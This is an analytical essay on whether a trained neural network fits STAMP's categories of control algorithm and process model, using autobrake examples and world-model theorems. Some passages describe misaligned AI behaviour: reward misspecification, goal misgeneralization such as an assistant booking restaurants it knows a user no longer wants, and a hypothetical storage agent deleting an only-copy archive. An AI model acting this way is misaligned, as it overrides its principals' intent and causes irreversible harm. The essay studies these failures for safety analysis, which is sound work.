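# Can a trained neural network be a STAMP control algorithm, and are its goals part of it?

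## Controllers, control algorithms and process models in STAMP

STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which software, people and organisations share control of a physical process. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, her 2004 paper, contrasts STAMP with the older practice of explaining an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank, the weakened metal giving way under pressure, and the fragments injuring someone. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control, meaning that the parts of the system responsible for enforcing a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, did not enforce it.

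One reason for the change is that a system can cause a loss even when every part works as specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. According to the usual reconstruction, the landing legs unfolded on schedule during the descent, and sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration. The computer received their signal, as required, and shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander was still about 40 metres up, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and it fell the rest of the way.

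Programmers had written the lander's software line by line, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from training. A similar accident could still happen with a trained network in charge of an airliner's automatic brakes. In this hypothetical case, the network sends no brake command after touchdown, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. The wheel sensors, computer power and hydraulics all work, and the network computes exactly the function it learned in training. An analyst using STAMP would still have to identify what was inadequate. Within the controller, it could be the control algorithm, which selects commands, or the process model, which holds the controller's picture of the aircraft. Research on AI raises another possibility, that the network had in some sense acquired the wrong aim, such as a smooth ride, which hard braking did not serve. To decide whether a trained network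 can be a control algorithm, and whether a wrong aim would then count as a flaw in that algorithm, the analyst first needs to know what STAMP means by these terms.

### The control loop and the four steps of STPA

A controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) shows a standard loop in which actuators carry the controller's commands to the process, sensors carry measurements back, and disturbances act on the process from outside. Loops can be stacked. An aircraft's crew sends commands to the automation, which sends commands to the brakes and flaps, so the automation is a controlled process in one loop and a controller in another. A diagram of all the loops together is a control structure.

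Leveson and Thomas caution that such a diagram shows functions, which need not match the physical components and connections, and that an arrow for a command does not mean the command will be obeyed. They also distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the sensor does not control the controller. Control actions, they write, are "always provided to achieve a goal", while a component can supply feedback without being involved in the goal that the feedback serves.

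System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on this model. The *Handbook*'s running example is an airliner's wheel brakes. A Brake System Control Unit commands the brakes, and its autobrake function applies them automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff. STPA has four steps.

1. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They name the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards: states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the brakes, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and insufficient deceleration on landing is a more specific version of it.
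2. They model the control structure.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning control actions that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it does harm when given, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action, or why a sound command would fail to take effect.

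In the third step, the context of an unsafe control action has to be the true state of the world. "The autobrake provides a brake command during a normal takeoff" is correct. Leveson and Thomas reject a version in which the autobrake brakes because it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing, since that version already contains a cause. The analyst thus judges the controller by its outputs until the fourth step, where loss scenarios require an account of how it works inside. A trained network raises few new difficulties before then. In the imagined overrun, for example, the missing brake command is an unsafe control action whatever produced it.

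### Control algorithm, process model and the four reasons for unsafe control

Leveson and Thomas write that the control algorithm "represents the controller's decision-making process" and determines which control actions the controller provides. They later add that this choice depends on the process model, previous control inputs and outputs, and other factors. The process model represents the controller's "internal beliefs", which may concern the controlled process or any other relevant aspect of the system or its environment. It is updated at least partly by feedback. Both software and people can have beliefs in this sense. For people, the *Handbook* uses the terms mental model and decision-making. In a brake controller, a belief can be just a stored variable with the value "on the ground".

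The division is clearer in notation, though this notation is an interpretation and does not come from the *Handbook*. Let *m* be the contents of the process model, *y* the latest feedback and *c* everything else that affects the choice of control action, such as commands from a higher-level controller. The control algorithm is a rule *A* that yields the next control action, *u* = *A*(*m*, *c*). Another rule, *U*, updates the process model, with new *m* = *U*(old *m*, *y*).

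In an appendix on the search for scenarios, Leveson and Thomas use a wider definition, under which an automated control algorithm both generates control actions and maintains the internal models. That puts both *A* and *U* inside the algorithm. They say it doesn't matter if a particular design keeps the updating separate. This is reasonable for hand-written software, because an engineer can point to the variable and to the code that changes it. In a network, nobody has marked off *m* from the rest, so the choice of definition affects how much of the network counts as the control algorithm.

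Their list of reasons why a controller might provide an unsafe control action, or omit a necessary one, has four entries:

- The controller fails physically, or loses power.
- The control algorithm is inadequate, whether as specified, as implemented, or through later change.
- Another controller supplies an unsafe control input.
- The process model is inadequate, because feedback is wrong, late or absent, or because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback.

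In one of Leveson and Thomas's autobrake scenarios, the aircraft lands, but processing delays inside the control unit make the brake command come too late. They give this as an example of an inadequate control algorithm, although every rule in the unit may be correct and the command may have been right when the calculation began. The category evidently includes the time the algorithm takes to run as well as mistaken rules.

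In another scenario, the unit is armed and the aircraft is rolling down the runway, but the unit sends no brake command because its process model shows the aircraft as already stopped. The anti-skid function pulses the brakes when the wheels begin to skid, and the wheel speed signal may briefly reach zero during the pulsing while the aircraft is still moving. Leveson and Thomas class this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. The rule that withholds braking from a stationary aircraft is sound, but the controller wrongly infers that the aircraft has stopped because a wheel has stopped turning.

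Both scenarios end in insufficient deceleration, but they need very different fixes. The delay calls for a limit on processing time. For the false belief, an engineer might compare wheel speed with the inertial reference unit, which the example design already uses to detect skids. Identifying a false belief is only a step towards finding something that can be changed, which is why Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at the words "flawed process model". In another of their examples, the process model shows the aircraft still in flight because no touchdown indication has arrived. They trace the missing indication to possible causes: wheels that hydroplane on a wet runway, a filter that delays the speed signal, a crosswind landing that produces conflicting air and ground signals, or a failed sensor or switch.

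The line between the control algorithm and the process model is less clear than these examples suggest. Suppose the autobrake sends no command because it assumes that an earlier command worked and that the aircraft is already braking. The chapter on basic STPA lists this as a common flaw in the control algorithm, even though it sounds like a false belief about the aircraft. The *Handbook*'s appendix describes the same pattern, with a command to an aircraft's elevator, as a flaw in the process model.

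Controller tuning, by contrast, belongs to the process model in Leveson and Thomas's account. A PID controller, a standard industrial type, computes its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, and engineers adjust three multipliers until the loop behaves well. Leveson and Thomas reason that these multipliers represent beliefs about the dynamics of the process, although one could easily take them for part of the control algorithm. Leveson had already made the distinction between process model and control algorithm less clear in 2004, when she required a process model to contain the current state, the ways the process can change state, and "the control laws", meaning the required relationship among the system variables. The 2011 book keeps that wording.

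This looseness probably matters little in everyday hazard analysis. An analyst who considers both headings will record the scenario under one of them, and the resulting safety requirement will be much the same either way. The looseness matters more when an argument depends on where the border lies, as when someone claims that a network's goals belong to its control algorithm.

### Where the goal stands

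Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a process from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics. She numbers them in her 2004 paper, where she credits Ashby's 1956 work, and names them in the book.

- Goal condition: the controller must have a goal or goals, for example to maintain a set point.
- Action condition: the controller must be able to affect the state of the system.
- Model condition: the controller must be, or contain, a model of the system.
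- Observability condition: the controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system.

A thermostat illustrates why the goal is listed separately from the model. Suppose a thermostat accurately reads 17 degrees and has a perfect model of how the heater warms the room. Without a set point, it still can't determine whether to switch the heater on. Raising the set point from 16 to 20 degrees makes it switch the heater on, although its information about the room hasn't changed.

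The book's wording does not separate the goal from the process model so clearly. The set point is the standard example of a goal. The control loop diagram in chapter 3 places set points in the controller, next to the control algorithms, but in chapter 4 Leveson describes a simple thermostat's process model as containing the set point and the current temperature. A few lines before the thermostat example, chapter 4 returns to the four conditions and says that in STAMP the goal is the set of safety constraints that each controller must enforce. This adds another ambiguity, because such a constraint is a requirement placed on the controller, and a controller can violate a requirement without having any contrary goal of its own, as the Mars lander's computer did.

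The *Handbook*'s causes of loss cover failures of all of Ashby's conditions except the goal condition, which has no heading. A failure of the model condition is listed as an inadequate process model. A failure of observability falls under missing or faulty feedback, and a failure of the action condition falls under scenarios in which a command is sent but not properly executed.

In his slides, Thomas makes it a condition that the controller must "have and prioritize appropriate goals", and he says that accidents and incidents occur because conditions of this kind were broken. An inappropriate goal is then a cause of accidents in its own right, but an analyst using the *Handbook*'s list would still have to decide which category it belongs in. The inadequate control algorithm is the natural choice, if only because the algorithm selects actions. But if a higher controller supplied the goal,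 it could count as an unsafe control input, and the thermostat passage would even allow someone to put it in the process model.

### Networks, policies and misalignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts. It passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*, adds another list of numbers *b*, and applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, giving the output *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The numbers in *W* and *b* are the network's weights (strictly, those in *b* are biases, but people often call both weights). In the imagined autobrake, the input might include wheel speeds and the load on the landing gear, and the output might be a level of brake pressure. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, but they do not set the weights by hand.

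Training sets the weights. In supervised training, engineers supply example inputs with the desired outputs, and an optimisation program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning does not require a list of right answers. The network acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. The optimisation program then changes the weights to make actions that led to higher total reward more probable. After training, the weights commonly stay fixed. An ordinary deployed network does not use the reward function when it acts, and the function need not even be on the machine.

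The result is a policy, which maps an agent's observations so far to the probabilities of its next actions. The usual notation is π(*a* | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the probability of action *a* given the observations up to time *t*. The policy is the whole input-output behaviour, and networks with quite different weights can implement the same one.

Suppose the designers of the brake network wrote a reward function with two penalties, one for each metre travelled beyond a target stopping point and one for harsh deceleration. Someone has to choose their relative weights. If the second penalty counts for too much, training may produce a network that brakes gently and overruns the stopping point on a wet runway, because the reward function favours this behaviour even though nobody wanted it. A network can also behave in unwanted ways when the reward function is well chosen. If all the simulated runways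 were dry, gentle braking may have scored well throughout training, and the network may continue to brake gently on a wet runway, where the same reward function would have penalised it.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when the objective it pursues differs from the one its designers intended. Some apply the word to a reward function that misstates what the designers wanted, others to a goal the network acquired in training, and others to little more than persistent unwanted behaviour. In the first two senses, misalignment differs from factual error. If a network classifies a wet runway as dry and brakes too lightly, the fault looks, in STAMP terms, like an inadequate process model. If it classifies the runway as wet but still brakes too lightly because its training favoured comfort, an analyst would more naturally look for the fault in whatever selects its actions.

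## Does a trained policy fit the definition of a control algorithm?

The trained brake network is one function from sensor readings to brake pressure. Whether it fits the definition of a control algorithm depends on how much of the controller that term covers. An analyst who says the network classified the runway correctly but braked too lightly has already assumed that its classification is separate from its choice of pressure.

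### A policy describes the whole controller

The update rule *U* and the selection rule *A* introduced above need only time indices to describe a controller in operation. Let *o*ₜ be the feedback at step *t*, *a*ₜ the control action, *m*ₜ the contents of the process model, and *c*ₜ any other inputs, such as commands from the crew. Then:

*m*ₜ = *U*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

*a*ₜ = *A*(*m*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

The previous action appears in the update because a controller may take account of a command it has just sent. Now start from some fixed *m*₀ and substitute one equation into the other. At the second step this gives *a*₂ = *A*(*U*(*U*(*m*₀, *o*₁, *a*₀), *o*₂, *a*₁), *c*₂). The intermediate beliefs have disappeared, and the action depends only on past observations, past actions and the other inputs. That is a policy. (If *A* chooses at random among several actions, the result is a set of probabilities,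 as in the general definition.)

So a policy is *U* and *A* together. The control algorithm in the narrow sense is only *A*, which takes a process model as its input, whereas a policy takes raw observations. If an analyst writes "neural network" in the control algorithm box and leaves the process model box empty, the analyst has nowhere to record scenarios like the one where a wheel stops turning and the brake unit wrongly infers that the aircraft has stopped.

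The wider definition in the *Handbook*'s appendix, under which the algorithm also maintains the internal models, suits a network better. In the same appendix, Leveson and Thomas draw a human controller with a single component that both generates control actions and updates mental models, because the two functions interact in ways an analyst could miss by separating them. For software, they see some advantage in separation, since it makes a program easier to change and perhaps to verify. A trained network doesn't separate the two functions, so it is more like their human controller than their automated one. But they still draw the mental models as distinct items, and nothing in a trained network is labelled as a model.

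A policy's input-output behaviour does not determine the two functions *U* and *A*, because at least two decompositions always give the same behaviour. In the first, *m* is a complete record of everything observed and done, *U* adds the latest entry, and *A* works out what to do. In the second, *U* works out in advance what to do under every possible command, *m* is the resulting table of actions, and *A* looks up the right row. Unless the feedback itself was wrong, the first makes every unsafe action a fault of the algorithm, while the second makes it a fault of the process model. Neither is a useful description, because a process model should be about the process, and a table of brake pressures, for example, does not describe a runway. But requiring *m* to be about the process is an extra condition that the input-output behaviour does not impose.

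### A wrong belief and a wrong rule can look the same

The problem remains when both decompositions are sensible. Suppose a runway is either dry or wet, and a spray sensor always correctly reports which. The designers want light braking on a dry runway and heavy braking on a wet one. The mistaken controller has the rule they wanted, but it records "dry" whatever the sensor reports, so it always brakes lightly. The lenient controller records the runway's state correctly but also brakes lightly in both cases.

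| Runway | Intended braking | Mistaken controller | Lenient controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Light | Records "dry", brakes lightly | Records "dry", brakes lightly |
| Wet | Heavy | Records "dry", brakes lightly | Records "wet", brakes lightly |

The mistaken controller thus has an inadequate process model, while the lenient controller has an inadequate control algorithm. Both controllers give the same output for every sensor reading, so nobody can tell them apart by observing landings, however many they observe.

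Correct behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. A controller could record "wet" on a dry runway and "dry" on a wet one, and brake heavily when its record shows "dry". It would always brake as the designers intended. One could say that its two errors cancel, or that it uses "dry" to mean wet. More generally, the policy is unchanged if *U* writes the contents of *m* under any reversible relabelling *h* and *A* undoes the relabelling before choosing. In ordinary software, variable names and documentation show what a stored value is supposed to mean, but nobody wrote any for a network's internal values.

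One kind of further evidence would be a second task that depends on the same belief. Suppose the controller also advises the crew on a speed for turning off the runway, with a lower speed when the runway is wet. After a wet landing, the mistaken controller advises the dry-runway speed, and the lenient one advises the lower speed. The mistaken controller could still be described as knowing the runway is wet and having two bad rules, but that description becomes less plausible with each new task in which it errs as if it believed the runway was dry.

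A more direct test is to change the internal state. If an engineer overwrites "dry" with "wet", the mistaken controller brakes heavily, while the lenient controller brakes lightly as before. But a lack of effect can also mean that the engineer changed the wrong variable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent test for networks. Researchers learn a map from a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input, to features of the world such as the position on a game board. They then alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this to prove that a network has a world model can be circular, because expecting consistent behaviour after the change comes close to assuming the model exists. This is less of a problem here, because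 the mistaken and lenient controllers both have a stored belief by construction, and the test only has to show whether correcting it is enough to correct the braking.

Finally, if the controller can answer questions, one can ask it whether the runway is wet. But the answer is also an output, and training may have produced a way of answering that has little to do with how the controller sets the brake pressure. Answering is best treated as one more task, informative to the extent that the answer and the braking depend on the same internal state.

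### What fixed parameters can represent

The example deals only with beliefs about the present state. The process model in the *Handbook* is broader, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider beliefs about dynamic behaviour, capabilities and future states as well. In a footnote, they include the tuned gains of a PID controller among these beliefs. Gains stay the same while the controller runs, as a deployed network's weights usually do. If fixed gains can represent beliefs about the process, some of what training leaves in the weights belongs to the process model, so a network does not divide into a process model in the activations, which change with each input, and a control algorithm in the weights.

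The footnote is only partly right, because a gain also reflects what the engineer wants. For example, in a simplified loop with only the proportional term, let *e*ₜ be the gap between the aircraft's speed and the target speed, and suppose each unit of brake command reduces the gap by *b*. The controller commands *K* times the gap, so the next gap is *e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *bK*)*e*ₜ. An engineer who wants each gap to be a fraction λ of the one before sets *K* = (1 − λ)/*b*.

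Now suppose that *K* is 0.25. The engineer may have believed that *b* was 2 and wanted the gap to halve at each step, or believed that *b* was 1 and wanted the gap to shrink by a quarter, perhaps for the passengers' comfort. If *b* is really 1, the gap shrinks by a quarter in either case. So the same gain could come from a false belief about the brakes or from a preference for gentle braking.

A PID controller's engineer can explain its design. For a network, the nearest substitute is its training record. If the simulated brakes were twice as effective as the real ones, the natural diagnosis is a false belief about the brakes. If the simulator was accurate but the reward function gave too much weight to comfort, the fault looks more like a preference. The training record can be quite good evidence of how the weights came to have their values, but it does not divide them into those that encode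 beliefs and those that encode the selection rule.

### Whether capable agents must have a model of the world

Even if behaviour on a single task can't distinguish a belief from a rule, it might still be possible to prove that any good controller must contain a process model. Ashby's model condition already rests on a similar assumption. People often cite the good regulator theorem, which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970, as the proof.

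Richens and colleagues, citing an earlier critique by Wentworth, argue that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, its unpredictability) must follow a deterministic policy. The theorem's interpreters then call that policy a model, treating the action it assigns to each state as a representation of that state. But the policy might assign the same action to every state. A controller that always brakes lightly could therefore be a "model" of the runway, which would not help an analyst looking for a belief about the runway.

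Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision from partial observations and receives a score, called its utility. The setting includes a causal model, which is a graph of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. They suppose that the environment can be changed in many ways, for instance by forcing a variable to a fixed value, and that the agent has an optimal policy for every such change and every random mixture of them. They show how to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, using only these policies and the utility function. To do this, they vary the mixture and work out the probabilities from the points at which the optimal decision changes. Near-optimal policies still give an approximate model, and when the shortfall in utility is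 small, the errors grow in proportion to it.

Richens and Everitt's result holds for almost all decision problems of the type they study, but that type excludes the usual STAMP loop. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment on which its utility depends. This assumption suits a classifier that labels a runway as wet, but not a brake controller, whose commands change the aircraft's speed. They note that their theorems don't cover Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, because each action affects the next state.

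The 2025 theorem drops that restriction and makes others. Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, in which it can reach every state from every other and in which the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent is deterministic and receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of them is its depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ is a bound on its relative failure rate. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An algorithm that only queries the agent's policy can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

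√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often light braking from a certain speed stops an aircraft before a marker. The agent can aim for a long series of attempts in which at most *r* succeed, or one in which more than *r* succeed, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses the second goal when *r* is small and eventually switches to the first as *r* rises. If it switches at about 70 in a series of 100, the probability of stopping in time is about 0.7. The proof needs good performance only on a fairly small set of such goals.

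For a probability *P* of 0.5, goals of depth 201 and δ of 0.25, the formula limits the error to about 0.06. If *P* is 0.01 instead, the limit is about 0.011, which is more than *P* itself, so the recovered model could put the probability at zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned some unlikely transitions. This matters for hazard analysis because an unlikely transition, such as the start of hydroplaning, may be the one that leads to the accident.

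They also prove that an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state. In their experiments, which used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the models recovered from them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

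*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because the proof relies on either-or goals, and an agent that always tosses a coin would satisfy a looser limit while revealing nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise, going from about 0.06 to about 0.09 in the same example with *P* at 0.5. The theorem also extends to agents that can't see the full state of the environment.

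Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of this extension. Even if all states looked identical to the agent, the theorem would still imply that a good enough agent's policy contains the environment's probabilities. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and because the agent only has to get the initial arithmetic right. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The setting also doesn't penalise delay, and Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. Brake controllers have deadlines, which is another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to them.

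### What the theorems leave open

These results make it hard to argue that a very capable general agent could have a control algorithm and no process model. They help much less in separating the two, partly because "world model" and "process model" don't fully overlap. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and lists uses that range from models of dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a model of dynamics, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. This resembles the belief about brake effectiveness in the PID example. In the *Handbook*'s brake scenarios, the trouble comes from a false belief about the present state, such as the belief that the aircraft is in flight. The 2025 theorem concerns agents that observe their environment fully and so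 don't need such beliefs, which means it doesn't cover how those beliefs go wrong.

A policy may also encode information that it doesn't use. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Their algorithm extracts the model by querying the policy as a whole, so it would work equally well whether the agent had a distinct internal simulator or had the same information spread across every weight.

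Finally, the algorithm recovers the true dynamics, to within an error, because it assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment. Under that assumption, a false belief would have to show up as incompetence. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that only requires the agent to perform well by its own internal model, and this variant recovers that model even if it is false. Applied to brakes, the variant assumes that the selection rule is roughly right and attributes whatever goes wrong to the beliefs. It would therefore diagnose a false belief in the lenient controller as well as in the mistaken one. Inferring a goal from behaviour, with the environment taken as known, also requires assumptions.

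The theorems all require behaviour under many goals or many changes to the environment, as the turn-off speed did in the brake example. In practice, this suggests that an analyst can learn little from a network that performs a single fixed braking task, and much more from one that accepts a wide range of instructions.

### Where a language-model controller ends

A language model accepts this range of instructions, but it is less clear which part of a working system should count as the controller. The model takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an agent built on it, a surrounding program supplies a prompt with standing instructions, carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a file system, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again. Many agents also save notes, usually called memory, for later use.

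The control algorithm might then be the weights, the function the model computes, or the weights together with the prompt, memory and tools. The weights are the weakest candidate. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to label a controller by its role, for instance "Autobrake Controller" rather than "Single Board Computer", and a file of weights is closer to the circuit board. The same weights may manage a company's storage in one agent and answer customers' questions in another, so they can't by themselves determine which control actions a controller selects. They still matter for a remedy, because retraining changes them.

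The function the model computes is a better candidate because it turns a situation into a proposed action, but it is still incomplete. The surrounding program sets how much randomness to allow in picking tokens, may block certain tool requests, and may drop the oldest text when there is too much for the model to process. Dropping text changes the information available to later decisions, so in an agent that does this, part of *U* is ordinary code.

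Suppose an agent manages a company's file storage. Its prompt includes an instruction to delete duplicates without asking whenever the disks are nearly full, and a saved note wrongly describes an archive as a duplicate. The agent deletes the archive, which was the only copy. If the controller is the model alone, the instruction is an unsafe control input from whoever wrote the prompt, and the note is incorrect information the controller received. If the controller is the whole agent, the instruction belongs to its control algorithm and the note to its process model, and the analyst has to find out how the false note got there. Both analyses are legitimate and could lead to the same repairs, but they place the fault in different parts of the system.

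Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give reasons for preferring the larger unit. Their adaptation of STPA to AI treats a model as one component of an AI system, and they observe that the performance of many commercial AI services depends on several models and other software working together. Their definitions of control algorithm and process model are close to the *Handbook*'s. These definitions fit a whole agent better than its model alone, because the whole agent receives the feedback and issues the commands.

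An analyst can start with the whole agent and divide it later. The *Handbook* first shows its example brake control unit as one controller, then divides it into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller in a later diagram. An analyst could likewise divide the storage agent into the trained model, the memory and the code that filters the agent's requests. Some of the process model would then be in plain text, unlike in the brake network. The text would not capture all of it, because the trained model may also use information in its weights or ignore a note when making a decision.

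How far the analysis should go may depend on who is doing it. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary of the whole system to include the parts its designers have some control over. A company that rents a model can rewrite the prompt and restrict the tools but can't retrain the weights. The model's developer can retrain them without knowing what every customer's prompt contains, and may also replace the model with a new version while the prompt and tools stay the same. The *Handbook*'s appendix describes a closely similar case, in which someone updates aircraft software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. Leveson and Thomas treat such updates as possible causes of unsafe control because an update can change both the control algorithm and the models it uses.

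## What a learned control algorithm can be inadequate against

Suppose investigators of the imagined runway overrun have ruled out everything except the network's choice of brake pressure. The sensors reported a wet runway, the network registered it and the computer ran normally, but the network still braked lightly. The fault therefore lies in the control algorithm. If the network braked lightly because training had given it the wrong aim, misalignment seems to be one kind of inadequate control algorithm.

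### The argument by elimination

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The network issued an unsafe control action.
2. The hardware running it did not fail.
3. No other controller gave it an unsafe control input.
4. Its process model was adequate.
5. A controller issues an unsafe control action only because of a physical failure, an unsafe control input, an inadequate process model or an inadequate control algorithm.

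An overrun alone does not establish the first premise. Leveson and Thomas describe hazards that arise without any unsafe control action, for example when the control unit sends a brake command after someone has switched the wheel brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the unit. A better action must also have been available. If the runway is so icy that no braking would stop the aircraft in time, the rule for choosing between brake pressures did not cause the overrun.

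The second premise is fairly easy to check. A memory fault that alters a stored weight is a physical failure even if the network keeps producing plausible commands, but an engineer can detect it by comparing the weights with a reference copy.

Training changes the rule, whereas a control input is something the rule acts on. This answers the objection to the third premise that training is itself an input from another controller, namely the developers. A bad training process is therefore consistent with a diagnosis of an inadequate control algorithm, because it explains how the algorithm became inadequate. The categories can also overlap. If a controller obeys an unsafe command that it had enough information to refuse, both the command and the rule for obeying it may be at fault.

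The fourth premise requires more than a correct belief about the runway, because the *Handbook*'s process model includes beliefs about other controllers. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although it knows that she now prefers video calls. An assistant that had not noticed the change would make the same bookings because of a false belief about Alice. The argument by elimination applies only to the assistant that knows what she wants, though people might call either one misaligned.

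The fifth premise is that the list of causes is exhaustive. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but they make no such claim for the four causes of those actions. They say that "in general" scenarios may involve these causes, and they call the more detailed causal model in their appendix "almost surely incomplete", particularly for unusual systems. If the list is not exhaustive, ruling out three causes doesn't prove the fourth. An inappropriate goal, which isn't listed separately, could be a fifth cause.

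One can make the premise true by definition. In the earlier notation, the selected action is *u* = *A*(*m*, *c*), where *m* is the process model and *c* is everything else that affects the choice. Suppose the hardware computes *A* faithfully, *m* and *c* contain enough true information to identify a safe action, and nothing in *c* calls for an unsafe one. If *u* is still unsafe, the fault must be in *A*, since *A* is defined as whatever else in the controller determines the action. The argument is then valid, but it shows only that the controller chose badly with good information, not what a good choice would have been or whether the bad one served any aim.

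### Three kinds of flaw, each with a specification

Leveson and Thomas list three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate: it can be flawed as specified, flawed as implemented, or become inadequate over time through changes or degradation. All three presuppose that someone specified an algorithm.

Ordinary software usually has a requirements document that an engineer can compare the code with. For people, Leveson and Thomas use written procedures in much the same way. In one of their scenarios, the brake control unit malfunctions and the crew receive a fault indication, but they don't switch the unit off because the operating procedures didn't include that step. Leveson and Thomas classify this as a problem with the control algorithm. The crew followed the procedures, so the flaw is in the procedures.

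Engineers don't write down which brake pressure a trained network should select for each combination of readings. If they could, they would have little need to train it. Something else has to serve as the specification, and there are several candidates.

The reward function is the obvious one for reinforcement learning. It does not list actions, but it does rank them by their results, so one can treat the policy with the highest expected reward as the specified algorithm. Suppose an aircraft touches down at 60 metres per second and should stop within 900 metres, which requires a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The reward function again has two penalties, one point for each metre of overrun and *ka*² points for a deceleration of *a*. Since the aircraft needs 1800/*a* metres to stop, the total penalty when it overruns is

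1800/*a* − 900 + *ka*².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*³ = 900/*k*. If *k* is at most 112.5, the best policy brakes just hard enough to stop at 900 metres. If the designers set *k* to 900, the best deceleration is 1 metre per second squared, and the aircraft passes its target by 900 metres. A network that did this would implement the reward function perfectly, so the error would be in the designers' specification.

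The training data are another candidate specification, and the only one in supervised training apart from the measure of error. They show the desired output for particular inputs and leave the rest open. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, the model asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluated an arithmetic expression containing them. When they then asked for the value of 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?". The reply is consistent with the ten examples, which all had unknowns, but it contradicts a written instruction in the prompt to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known. If the instruction is the specification, the model implemented it badly, but if the examples are, the model met a specification that had a gap in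 it.

Developers of some language models publish much longer written instructions, called model specifications or constitutions. These resemble the crew's procedures. They can cover situations that training never included, and readers can check a model's conduct against them. But they are open to interpretation, and developers still have to turn them into training data and rewards. The result can depart from the document at either step.

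Finally, an analyst could use only the safety constraints, without a specification of the algorithm. STPA produces these constraints by inverting the unsafe control actions. For the example brake unit, one constraint is that the autobrake must not provide less than a certain level of braking during the landing roll. Leveson and Thomas say that such constraints are requirements on the control algorithm, and that failing to communicate or verify them can itself cause unsafe control. The constraints apply to a network just as they do to handwritten code, whatever reward function or data was used to train it.

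The diagnosis depends on the standard chosen. Suppose again that training with a reasonable reward function, but only on simulated dry runways, produced a network that brakes too gently on wet ones.

| Standard | Diagnosis of gentle braking on a wet runway |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Flawed implementation, because the function would have penalised the overrun |
| Training data | No violation, because the data contain no wet runways |
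| Written description of intended behaviour | Flawed implementation if it covers wet runways, flawed specification if it omits them |
| Safety constraints | Inadequate, with nothing to show whether specification or implementation is at fault |

The safety constraints are the most reliable basis for the general label because an analyst can apply them without reconstructing how the network was made. But they can't be used to distinguish the finer kinds, and they cover only the harms the analyst has listed as hazards. For example, a scheduling assistant that keeps booking restaurants the user doesn't want may violate no safety constraint.

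### Mapping the flaws to failures of training

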